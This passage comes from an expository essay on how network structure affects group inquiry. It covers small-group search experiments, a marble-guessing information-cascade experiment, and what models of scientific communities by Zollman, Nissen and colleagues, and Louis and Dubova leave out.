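Psychologists and economists have tested some of these ideas on small groups. According to Angere and Olsson (2016), studies in several disciplines have found that dense communication harms group performance in a wide range of cases. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which people search for the best of many options and can see what their neighbours in a network have tried. Limiting what participants saw sometimes improved the group's result, because they explored more options. Rosenstock and colleagues note that in one such experiment, by Mason and colleagues (2008), the less connected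 groups seemed to do better on the harder searches, as the revised version of Zollman's result predicts.

Another kind of experiment shows how copying can hide evidence. People take turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Each draws three marbles in private and hears only the earlier guesses. Suppose three people have said "red", and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which is enough to cancel the fourth person's draw, and the second person's guess adds a little more evidence for red. The fourth person sensibly says "red", and so does everyone after that, whatever they draw. The group can settle on the wrong colour even if all the marbles drawn, taken together, favoured the right one.

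Real groups mostly wasted information in this way, as the theory predicts. But some participants trusted their own marbles over other people's guesses, which gave later participants new evidence. In other experiments, where people repeatedly revised their estimates after seeing other people's, the group's answer was biased towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections.

These results support the claim that variety helps on hard problems, but they provide little evidence about the other mechanisms. Participants in a search task get the real score of each option they try, so an option that looks successful usually is, whereas Louis and Dubova's agents had no such feedback. The groups are also small, and Zollman observes that rearranging the connections among thousands of people would be difficult or impossible, which is why researchers rely on models.

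### What the models leave out

In three of the four models, the agents do not invent theories. Zollman's agents choose between two treatments, Akerlof and Michaillat's scientists inherit one of two paradigms, and Nissen and colleagues' researchers test a single claim. Success in these models means choosing the right answer from a list that already contains it, so the models cannot address Stanford's worry about theories nobody has thought of. Louis and Dubova's agents do build new theories, but they all use the same statistical method, and each can hold only one theory at a time.

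The models also treat theories as separate. In practice, a false claim accepted as fact may contradict other accepted facts, and Nissen and colleagues think such conflicts eventually force scientists to reconsider it. They intend their model for modest facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. It does not apply to conclusions such as the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on a huge body of research and have survived attacks by well-funded opponents.

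None of the models includes the competition for credit that Hull described. Competition could improve the results, for instance by giving a rival a reason to publish a failure, or make them worse, since scientists who want quick recognition may crowd into whichever theory seems to be winning.

The models also concern accuracy more than truth. An agent in Zollman's network behaves the same way whether its goal is the true theory or merely the most effective one, and Louis and Dubova score a theory only by how well it predicts.
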